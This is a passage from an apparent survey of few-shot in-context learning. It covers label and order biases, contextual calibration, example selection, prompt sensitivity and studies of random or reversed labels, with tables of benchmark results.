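Majority-label bias is a tendency to predict whichever answer is most common in the prompt. It is clearest when the prompt contains more positive than negative reviews, but it also affects tasks without fixed labels. On LAMA, which asks the model to complete factual statements such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of the 2.7-billion-weight model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have. The bias also explains why a single example can lower the score. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 types, the same model scored 36.0% with no examples and 25.9% with one, because it often repeated the one label it had seen.

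Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the most common answer among the examples. After three positive example reviews and then one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of test reviews negative. On LAMA, it repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than was correct, and the fourth example's 16.1 points more often.

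Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour answers that were common in its pretraining data. On the DBPedia classification test, where every category is equally frequent, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The more common a label's name was on the web, the more often GPT-3 predicted it (a correlation of 0.67). Similarly, GPT-J multiplied more accurately when the numbers were common in its pretraining data.

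The combined effect is usually a simple shift in the probabilities. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, including many negative ones, but it still gave the positive ones higher probabilities. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this shift by requiring a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 before counting a review as positive, and accuracy reached 94%.

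### Contextual calibration

Finding the right dividing line normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues estimate it without any, by measuring what the model predicts when there is nothing to classify:

1. Write the prompt with its examples as usual, but put "N/A" where the test input would go.
2. Record the probability of each label, scaled so that they add up to 1. A prompt that favoured no label would give equal numbers.
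3. Put the real test input in the same prompt and record the probabilities again.
4. Divide each real probability by its "N/A" counterpart and predict the label with the highest result.

As a formula:

score(label) = P(label given examples and input) ÷ P(label given examples and "N/A")

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, but gives "N/A" 0.8.

| | Positive | Negative |
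|---|---|---|
| Probability for the review | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First row divided by second | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Scaled to add up to 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The prediction flips to negative because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review. With two labels, the division has the same effect as raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.8. Holtzman and colleagues' correction for multiple-choice answers also divides by a baseline, but here the baseline prompt contains the examples, so this correction also adjusts for their balance and order. It has to be recomputed whenever the prompt changes, and it requires access to the label probabilities.

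Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string. Random keystrokes worked about as well. The table shows accuracy with four examples, averaged over five random sets, with the standard deviation across sets in brackets. The AG News task is to classify news articles by topic, and the TREC task is to classify questions by type.

| Test | GPT-3 size (weights) | Before | After |
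|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 175 billion | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| TREC | 175 billion | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) |
| DBPedia | 175 billion | 84.6 (5.8) | 86.9 (4.0) |
| SST-2 | 2.7 billion | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) |
| SST-2 | 175 billion | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| LAMA | 175 billion | 62.0 (2.4) | 61.8 (2.9) |

Calibration helped most where the uncalibrated score was poor and unstable, as one would expect if it removes a bias without adding skill. On AG News, it nearly matched the best correction of the same form that the researchers could fit using labelled data.

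Other tests were less favourable. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried calibration on GPT-2 with every possible pair of examples in both orders. Accuracy was much higher but still varied widely between prompts. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports that calibration raised the open model BLOOM's average over nine datasets from 75.8% to 78.4% with eight examples. One dataset, which went from 48.9% to 73.9%, accounts for that whole rise, and another fell from 78.6% to 75.8%. The method also adjusts the model to give every label equal probability when the input is "N/A", which is the wrong target when one label is much more common than the others.

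### Choosing an order without labels

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by running four SST-2 examples, two of each label, in all 24 possible orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion weights. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. An order that worked well on one model did not reliably work well on another. One order scored 88.7% on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another, and the 24 orders' scores on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-weight GPT-3 models were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

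Most of the bad orders had the same symptom, which was that the model gave almost every input the same label. That is visible without knowing the right answers, so Lu and colleagues used it to choose an order:

1. Put the examples in each of the 24 orders and let the model continue the text, so that it makes up new inputs in the same style.
2. Pool these inputs and throw away the labels the model attached to them, since they may be wrong.
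3. Have the model label the whole pool under each order.
4. Compute the entropy of the labels, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the pool that received each label. Keep the orders with the highest entropy.

If the model labels 95 of 100 invented reviews positive with the examples in one order, the entropy of its labels is 0.20. If it labels 55 positive and 45 negative with another order, the entropy is 0.69, about the maximum for two labels, so the method ranks that order higher.

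Across 11 classification tasks, keeping the top four orders of the examples raised accuracy by an average of 13% relative to using all the orders. On SST-2, it raised the accuracy of GPT-2 with 0.8 billion weights from 74.5% to 84.8%, while the four orders that were actually best averaged 88.9%. Choosing orders by holding back two of the four examples as a test gave only 75.1%.

High entropy means that a model isn't giving every input the same label, but not that its labels are right, since a model that guesses at random also spreads its labels evenly. The evidence for the largest model is also thin, because cost limited the test of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 to two sets of examples and 12 orders of each. It scored 93.9% on SST-2 with or without the method. The clearest gains were on harder tasks, such as telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where accuracy rose from 71.2% to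 76.3%.

### Choosing examples that resemble the question

Liu and colleagues replaced random examples with ones similar to the test question. They used an encoder, a smaller model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test question, they found the closest questions in a labelled training set and put them in the prompt with their answers.

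GPT-3 scored 28.6% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, when given 64 random examples, and 41.6% when given 64 examples similar to the question being asked. Choosing similar examples also raised its score from 41.0% to 50.2% on WebQuestions and, with only ten examples, from 59.2% to 62.4% on TriviaQA. Copying the answer to the most similar training question scored 24.0% on Natural Questions, so GPT-3 was doing more than repeating the answer from the closest example.

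Similar examples seem to help in two ways. Some show which sense of a question is intended. Asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 answered "the Library of Congress" after random examples, but correctly named Melvil Dewey after similar questions whose answers were people, such as where the name Jack Russell came from. Other examples supply part of the answer. For a question about what a garden in Delhi was modelled on, the examples included a training question whose answer mentioned Persian architecture, and the correct answer was a Persian garden, so this part of the gain is closer to looking something up than to learning a task.

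The method needs a large stock of labelled questions, 79,000 for Natural Questions, and accuracy rose as the stock grew. Once the examples were similar to the test question, their order hardly mattered: five different orders scored between 41.6% and 42.8%. Lu and colleagues note that this contradicts their own result, but their set-up was different, with a few random examples and a small set of possible labels.

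Choosing examples by similarity has helped newer models only modestly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, tested Llama 3-8B on five classification tasks. The model averaged 66.4% with no examples, 73.3% with random ones and 74.8% with similar ones chosen by a standard search method. Their own method, which averaged 77.6%, draws random sets of examples until a small trained model predicts that one will lead to a correct answer. On SST-2, where the model already scored 94.7% with no examples, neither random nor similar examples made any real difference.

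### The true few-shot objection

Researchers usually rely on labelled data to choose a prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that most few-shot results therefore use far more than a few examples. GPT-3 is one of their cases, since Brown and colleagues used development data to choose both the wording and the number of examples. They call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the examples in the prompt are the only labelled data used for any decision, including the choice of wording. They say a tuned method should be compared with an ordinary system trained on all the labelled data the method used, including the data used for tuning.

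To see what difference this makes, they gave nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, five examples for each of the 41 kinds of fact in LAMA. Each kind had about 12 candidate wordings. One way they chose between wordings was cross-validation, which puts four of the examples in the prompt, measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been held out once. They averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples so that the result would not depend on a lucky order.

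The wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between average and best. For most model sizes, cross-validation had about a 56% chance of beating a randomly chosen wording and about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help. Results were similar on three language-understanding tasks with wordings from earlier papers, including the GPT-3 paper.

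The same problem affects methods that train on the examples. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot system on SuperGLUE, had a published average of 77.3. When Perez and colleagues chose two of its training settings by cross-validation on 32 examples, it averaged 73.0, below the two older systems it had appeared to beat.

The objection is right about how labelled examples should be counted. Someone with only 32 labelled examples should not expect to match the score of a team that also had hundreds of development questions. Even some of the remedies for unstable prompts relied on labels. Zhao and colleagues chose their combination of empty inputs because it did best on AG News, and Lu and colleagues kept the top four orders because early experiments favoured that number.

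The objection is weaker as a challenge to what GPT-3 could do. A shortfall of 5 to 7 points would wipe out GPT-3's narrow lead over BERT-Large on SuperGLUE, but not its large gain from examples on WebQuestions. The shortfall is probably also a little overstated, because the "best" wording was picked for doing best on the test questions, and some of its lead will have been luck. A tuned score still shows what a model can do with a well-chosen prompt, but it is a poor measure of how much labelled data the result required. Perez and colleagues also acknowledge that other ways of choosing a prompt might work better than those they tried.

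### Newer models

Order still matters, but the effect is smaller than it was in 2021. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and ran each set in ten orders. Scores had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when the examples changed. Lu and colleagues had measured a standard deviation of 10.7 points on SST-2 for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the newer prompts contained more examples and most of the tasks were different.

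Li and colleagues found a nearly optimal order of examples by trying up to 128 orders on about 250 labelled questions. Perez and colleagues object to this kind of tuning. It also has to be repeated for each task, because the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

Punctuation can have a much larger effect. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the examples, testing 30 symbols such as commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap between the best and worst symbol was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned. By choosing the symbol, they could rank any of the three models first. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

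These are extremes. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the symbols, so a score like the one with "?" was rare. Su and colleagues describe their set-up, which puts the examples and the question in a single user message, as naive and not designed to get the best score from any model. A line break worked well as the separator, and telling Qwen2.5-7B which symbol separated the examples raised its score by 14.2 points. They also cite earlier work in which order mattered much less when prompts had hundreds of examples.

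Studies disagree on whether larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In the tests by Su and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B was no less sensitive to the separator than the 8B version, and on one test its scores varied more. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger ones were less sensitive. They also found less sensitivity in instruction-tuned models than in base models, and in prompts with examples than in prompts without. Su and colleagues measured changes in scores, whereas Qin and colleagues estimated how much each combination of words in a question contributes to the probability of the right answer. They then measured how much those contributions changed after a trivial edit to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Many contributions changed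 a lot even when the final answer stayed the same, so a model's score can be steady when these contributions are not.

Scores can vary widely even when the prompt contains no examples. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 instruction-tuned open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions, without examples, under 26 defensible set-ups. One model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89%, and four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up. The choice between reading the model's written answer and comparing the likelihoods of the options mattered more than the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. Part of the variation in few-shot scores may therefore come from how researchers determine a model's answer.

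None of these tests included the strongest models of 2026, so they leave open how much of the sensitivity remains there.

### A small study with a scoring bug

A fault in how answers are extracted from a model's output can also be mistaken for an effect of the examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) gave five models the same 200 AG News articles with zero to eight examples. The table shows F1 averaged over the four topics, where 1 is perfect.

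| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first version of the code | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
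| Llama 3.3 70B, corrected code | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

When prompts included five examples, the first version of the code that extracted topics from the models' answers found no topic in 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers and counted those answers as wrong. Correcting the code raised the model's F1 from 0.256 to 0.785. Without the correction, Llama 3.3 70B would have ranked last of the five models with five examples, although it was the most accurate without any.

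Dwivedi and Soni say that the old code failed because the model wrote whole sentences instead of just the topic. But the code they print searches for the topic's name anywhere in the answer, so it should have handled whole sentences. The sample answer they quote is also longer than the 20 tokens they allowed. The bug clearly affected the score, but its cause is unclear.

The study covers only one dataset and 200 articles, and the gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini are within the range of chance. It used one fixed set of examples, arranged by topic, for each number of examples. A prompt with one, two or three examples cannot show all four topics, so the majority-label and recency biases could account for some of the drop in Llama 3.3 70B's score. Dwivedi and Soni suggest instead that a few examples set off longer reasoning that interferes with the answer, but they did not test this.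 They also sort the five models into four types of behaviour, so most of the types describe a single model. The large changes, such as Llama 3.1 8B's jump with a single example, are too big to come from chance in the sampling of articles, but they could still depend on the particular examples in the prompt.

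## What the model takes from the examples

Each example in a few-shot prompt carries several kinds of information at once, and the rule that links input to output is only one of them. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, distinguish four:

- the format, in which an input comes first and a short answer follows
- the label space, which is the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative"
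- the distribution of inputs, which is the kind of text to expect, such as sentences from film reviews
- the mapping, which is the rule that decides which answer goes with which input

A model that can already judge sentiment might need only the first three. An experimenter can find out which kinds a model uses by corrupting one or two of them and measuring how far the score falls. These invented prompts show how.

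```
Correct examples
A warm and funny film. -> positive
Two hours of my life gone. -> negative

Random labels (spoils the mapping)
A warm and funny film. -> negative
Two hours of my life gone. -> negative

Random words as labels (spoils the mapping and the label space)
A warm and funny film. -> bucket
Two hours of my life gone. -> evening

Unrelated inputs (spoils the mapping and the kind of input)
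The council will meet on Thursday. -> positive
Exports of tin rose in May. -> negative

No labels (spoils the format)
A warm and funny film.
Two hours of my life gone.
```

### The small cost of random labels

Min and colleagues ran such tests on six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, the largest being the base version of GPT-3. They scored each model in two ways. Direct scoring compares the probability of each label after the input. Channel scoring compares the probability of the input after each label, for example whether "A warm and funny film" is more likely to follow "positive" or "negative". The tests covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, with 16 examples in the prompt. Because of the cost, they ran GPT-3 and one other large model on only six of the datasets.

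Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Corrupting the other kinds of information usually lowered scores more. Unrelated inputs lowered them by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Random words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, but by at most 2 under channel scoring, in which the model never has to produce a label. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, the examples either didn't help or lowered scores.

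Min and colleagues conclude that their models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means capturing the mapping from inputs to labels in the examples. The models get that mapping from pretraining, where they see plenty of praise near the word "positive", and the examples help them apply it. Min and colleagues infer that few-shot prompting may fail on a task whose mapping the model did not pick up in pretraining. They accept that the models do learn in a looser sense, which includes adapting to the format, the labels and the kind of input.

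The averages hide some large effects. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Several models also scored no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets under direct scoring, even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower those scores much.

### Why later studies found that labels matter more

Yoo, Kim and colleagues, in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), looked at datasets one at a time. They gave GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX prompts with different shares of correct labels, on 17 classification datasets, and fitted a straight line to the results:

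accuracy = *a* + *b* × (percentage of labels that are correct)

The slope *b* measures how much accuracy depends on the labels being correct. In their own set-up it averaged 0.309, so each percentage point of labels that they made wrong lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. On a task with two possible answers, random labels are right half the time, so this line implies a drop in accuracy of about 15 points, several times what Min and colleagues reported.

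The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value came from a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J was up to 80 points more accurate with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Where the slope was under 0.1, the model could barely do the task. Label balance explains some of the variation. In a dataset where one label is much more common, making labels wrong also changes which label is most common in the prompt, and models tend to repeat that label. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in prompts for such datasets, the slope fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

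They also found that channel scoring, which Min and colleagues used for their main classification results, makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels. Longer task descriptions and the calibration method of Zhao and colleagues have the same effect. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in how the teams ran their tests.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy, because the probability can change a lot before the model's answer does. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples from zero up to the most that would fit. LLaMA-2-70B did worse on all nine when the examples had random labels. The average log-probability of the correct label fell by 0.51 on SST-2, by 0.80 on AG News and by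 only 0.04 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. The fall of 0.51 means that the correct label was typically 1.7 times as probable when the examples had correct labels.

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

1. They measured only accuracy and F1.
2. They kept to 16 examples, and the damage from random labels grows with more.
3. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
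4. Some of their scores were probably close to guessing.

To rule out a familiar mapping, Kossen and colleagues also built a task from private messages between two of them, which no model could have seen in training. The model had to say who wrote each message. Every model but one beat guessing, and the larger ones did better. Telling writers apart is a familiar kind of task, but only the labelled messages could show which style belonged to whom, so the models that beat guessing must have used the labels.

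Together, the replies overturn the claim that models ignore the mapping from inputs to labels. A narrower version of Min and colleagues' finding still holds, which is that on familiar tasks, small models get much of their benefit from examples without relying on correct labels.

### Task recognition and task learning

Jane Pan and colleagues at Princeton, in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition (identifying a familiar task) and task learning (picking up a new mapping) separately on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. They compared three kinds of prompt:

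- Correct labels allow both recognition and learning.
- Random labels in natural words allow only recognition, since the pairing says nothing useful.
- Abstract labels, such as numbers, letters or symbols, with no task description, allow only learning, since the labels mean nothing by themselves.

The third kind of prompt reassigned the labels at random for every test question. Even numeric labels are not neutral, because models tend to associate "0" with negative sentiment.

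With random labels, accuracy hardly changed as models grew or prompts got longer. Even a small model can recognise the task, since a GPT-3 model with only 350 million weights beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, adding examples helped small models little, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones, and LLaMA-65B did slightly worse. The improvement was smaller on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is harder than judging sentiment.

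The flat curve for random labels may not be a clean measure of task recognition. Kossen and colleagues point out that a capable model might detect that the answers in the prompt are random and produce random answers itself. If larger models are better at both recognising tasks and reproducing randomness, the two effects could cancel out.

Abstract labels also test only a narrow kind of learning. A model that learns that "1" means a good review has learned a new name for a category it already had. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that mapping the examples to concepts from pretraining could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

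The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition went with worse few-shot performance. The researchers also combined two small models adaptively, and together these outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

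### Labels that contradict the model's prior

Reversed labels are a harder test than abstract ones, because the model has to go against what the words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in a growing share of the examples, until every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". They left the labels of the test questions unchanged, so at that point a model that relied only on its prior knowledge would keep its normal accuracy, and one that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%.

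| Share of labels reversed | Model that keeps its prior | Model that follows the examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 20% |

The table shows the two extremes for a model that normally gets 80% right.

The prompts had 16 examples of each label, and the results are averages over six tasks. Small models changed little. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell to about 50% with every label reversed but no lower, so the examples cancelled their prior without replacing it. Google's PaLM base models, which range from 8 billion to 540 billion weights, got as low as 31%, which means following the reversed rule 69% of the time. (Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell clearly below 50%.)

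When Jerry Wei and colleagues instead replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. On a hate speech dataset, the jump came between 8 billion and 62 billion. Wei and colleagues call both abilities emergent, but each dataset had only 100 test questions, so an ability just above chance would have been hard to detect.

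Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that large models override their prior. In their tests, models could follow reversed labels well enough to beat guessing, but they stayed much less certain than with normal labels, and the gap stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped at first and then made no difference. The models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than normal labels but faster than reversed ones.

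The two studies agree more than this suggests. PaLM's 31% also shows incomplete reversal, so "override" is too strong a word when much of the prior remains. Model size alone does not explain the difference. Falcon-40B learned reversed sentiment labels better than chance in Kossen and colleagues' tests, while GPT-3, with more than four times as many weights, did not in Jerry Wei and colleagues' tests. The number of examples and the models' training also differed.

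### Averaging over possible tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory that covers both task recognition and the influence of the model's prior. A web page usually sticks to one kind of content. A biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing, and the same ability could let it infer which task a prompt shows. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the most likely pattern is name then nationality, so "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish".

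In this account the model's prediction is an average over possible tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

P(answer given prompt) = Σ P(answer given task and input) × P(task given examples)

The sum runs over all the tasks, and each task's weight is proportional to its prior times the probability of the examples under that task.

A few-shot prompt does not look like a normal document, because no biography jumps from Einstein to Gandhi to Curie. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still approaches the best possible one if the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from these unnatural jumps. Longer examples carry more evidence. Some of that evidence is in the inputs, which would help explain why Min and colleagues found that the kind of input matters even when the labels are wrong.

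Suppose a model assigns a prior probability of 0.99 to ordinary sentiment labelling and 0.01 to the same task with reversed labels. Each example in the prompt has a reversed label, which has a probability of 0.9 under the reversed task and 0.1 under the ordinary one, so each example favours the reversed task nine to one. The last column shows the probability that the model calls a new, clearly good review "negative".

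| Examples | Odds, reversed to ordinary | Weight of the reversed task | P("negative") for a good review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Two examples are not quite enough to overcome the prior, but a third makes the reversed task the more likely one. A stronger prior only delays the change. If the reversed task had a prior probability of one in a million, the change would take seven examples.

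### Where the account fits

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text, in which they controlled every hidden "concept" that could generate a document. When they trained on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When all the text came from one concept, leaving nothing to infer, extra examples did not help. The models also failed on concepts absent from pretraining, as the theory predicts for a task with a prior of zero.

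The account also predicts that examples help only as far as they rule out other tasks. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Both "capital" and "largest city" fit the two examples, so neither gains weight over the other, and whether the model answers Washington or New York depends on its prior. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul instead rules out "capital", because neither city is one.

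Tong and colleagues then tested the idea on a task that gives a country and asks for a sport. Some prompts used countries with a distinctive national sport, so the examples pointed to one rule. Others used sports that several rules could explain. With eight examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 55.9% when the examples identified the rule and 16.4% when they were ambiguous. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 60.2% and 20.2%. The gap was about 40 points for both models, and the larger one was only slightly better at guessing the intended rule from ambiguous examples. This is one task, but it suggests that a low score on a test with randomly drawn examples may only mean that the examples did not determine the task.

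In a second test, the examples were three-digit sums written with the wrong operator. When every example used "×" for addition, each further example changed Qwen3-235B-A22B's probabilities for the correct digits less. When each example used a different wrong operator, the probabilities kept jumping, even with close to 50 examples. Consistent evidence for one unusual notation seems to add up, as the theory predicts, but Tong and colleagues used only one test sum.

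### Where the account does not fit

In the two-task illustration, only the number of reversed examples matters, but real models also respond to the order of the examples. When Kossen and colleagues gave models prompts with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed labels, the models leaned towards whichever kind came last. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points even in the small models that Xie and colleagues trained under conditions designed to suit the theory.

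The reversed-label results are a second problem for the account. A learner like the one in the table would become nearly certain after a handful of examples, but GPT-3 had at best cancelled its prior after 32. The account could still hold if the model treats each label as weak evidence, which the random-label results also suggest. In the illustration, 16 random labels would include at least ten reversed ones in 23% of prompts, and the learner would then follow the wrong rule, so random labels would do far more damage than Min and colleagues saw. But if a theorist can adjust both the prior and the strength of the evidence, the theory can fit almost any accuracy curve, which makes it hard to refute with such curves.

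Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoid this problem with a test that does not depend on the prior. Suppose the order of the data carries no information and a Bayesian learner gives the next label a 0.7 chance of being positive. Its forecast for the label after that must also be 0.7, averaged over the possible values of the next label. Otherwise the learner could predict how its forecast would change, and should already have changed it. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found that language models violated it, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

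This rules out the exact theory, but the averaging formula is still a useful approximation. It explains why ambiguous examples fail and why familiar tasks need few examples, but it does not reliably predict how many examples it takes to change a model's predictions.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples with correct labels can sometimes do a lot of harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the inputs of examples while keeping every answer right, then tested instruction-tuned models on unedited questions.

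The 32 sentiment examples came from SST-2, and some sentences were edited to change their meaning and their labels. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say...", with the label "negative". The eight logic examples came from ProverQA, a set of reasoning puzzles. Irrelevant facts were added and the premises were shuffled, but the correct reasoning and answer stayed the same. The 16 mathematics examples were word problems with irrelevant numbers added, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are.

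| Test | Model | No examples | All examples clean | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Logic, hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Logic, hard | Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 67.6 |
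| Logic, hard | Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| Mathematics, complex | Llama-2-7B | – | 50.5 | 45.1 | 28.2 |
| Mathematics, complex | Llama-2-70B | – | 53.4 | 53.5 | 55.9 |

The most striking result was on sentiment, where Llama-2-7B did far worse with 32 correct but edited examples than with none and came close to guessing. In logic, editing the examples mostly reduced their benefit without removing it, and made almost no difference on the easy puzzles. On complex mathematics problems, the edits harmed only the smallest model. Larger and newer models mostly stayed accurate, though Llama-2-70B fell from 100.0% to 87.6% on sentiment, while Llama-2-13B fell only to 97.3%.

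General disruption of the prompt does not explain the sentiment results. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the example sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama-2-7B still scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 95.1%. They suggest that the edited examples make reversal look like part of the rule, so that the model applies it to ordinary sentences too.

They also tested models on edited sentences, where Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% with no examples, 48.0% after 32 ordinary examples and 88.7% after 32 edited ones. Ordinary examples were just as harmful when the test sentences were edited, so the damage comes from a mismatch between the examples and the question, not from either kind of example in itself. Matching examples did not always help, however. Two of the smallest models, from the Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 families, did worse on edited sentences as they saw more edited examples.

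The tests do not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that a small model copies its answer from the most similar-looking example. An edited sentence and its original differ by only a word or so but have opposite labels, so a model that copied this way would get exactly these sentences wrong. When Qiu and colleagues made the edited sentences look less like the originals, the harm was milder at low shares of edited examples, which fits this explanation. Whatever the cause, a correct example can still mislead, so checking the labels is not enough to make a prompt safe.

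### Examples that show how to use the rest of the prompt

The four kinds of information in Min and colleagues' list all describe the task. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found, in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, that examples also get a model to use something it has already worked out from the prompt.

In the puzzle, each square of a grid holds a fruit. The model sees only a list of fruits that records a random walk of 48 to 80 steps between neighbouring squares. It must name the fruit two squares to the right of a given one. A few solved pairs for the same grid show which direction counts as right, since the walk alone cannot. Earlier work had found that models fail at this even though their internal activity contains a rough map of the grid.

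Matsutani and colleagues put complete solved puzzles before the question, each with its own walk and arrangement of fruits, so the model could not copy an answer from one to the next. They tested Qwen3 base models with 4 billion, 8 billion and 14 billion weights on five grid shapes, with 0 to 32 solved puzzles. Accuracy rose with the number of solved puzzles in every case, though the gains became smaller as more were added. Solved puzzles helped even when their grids were a different shape from the question's.

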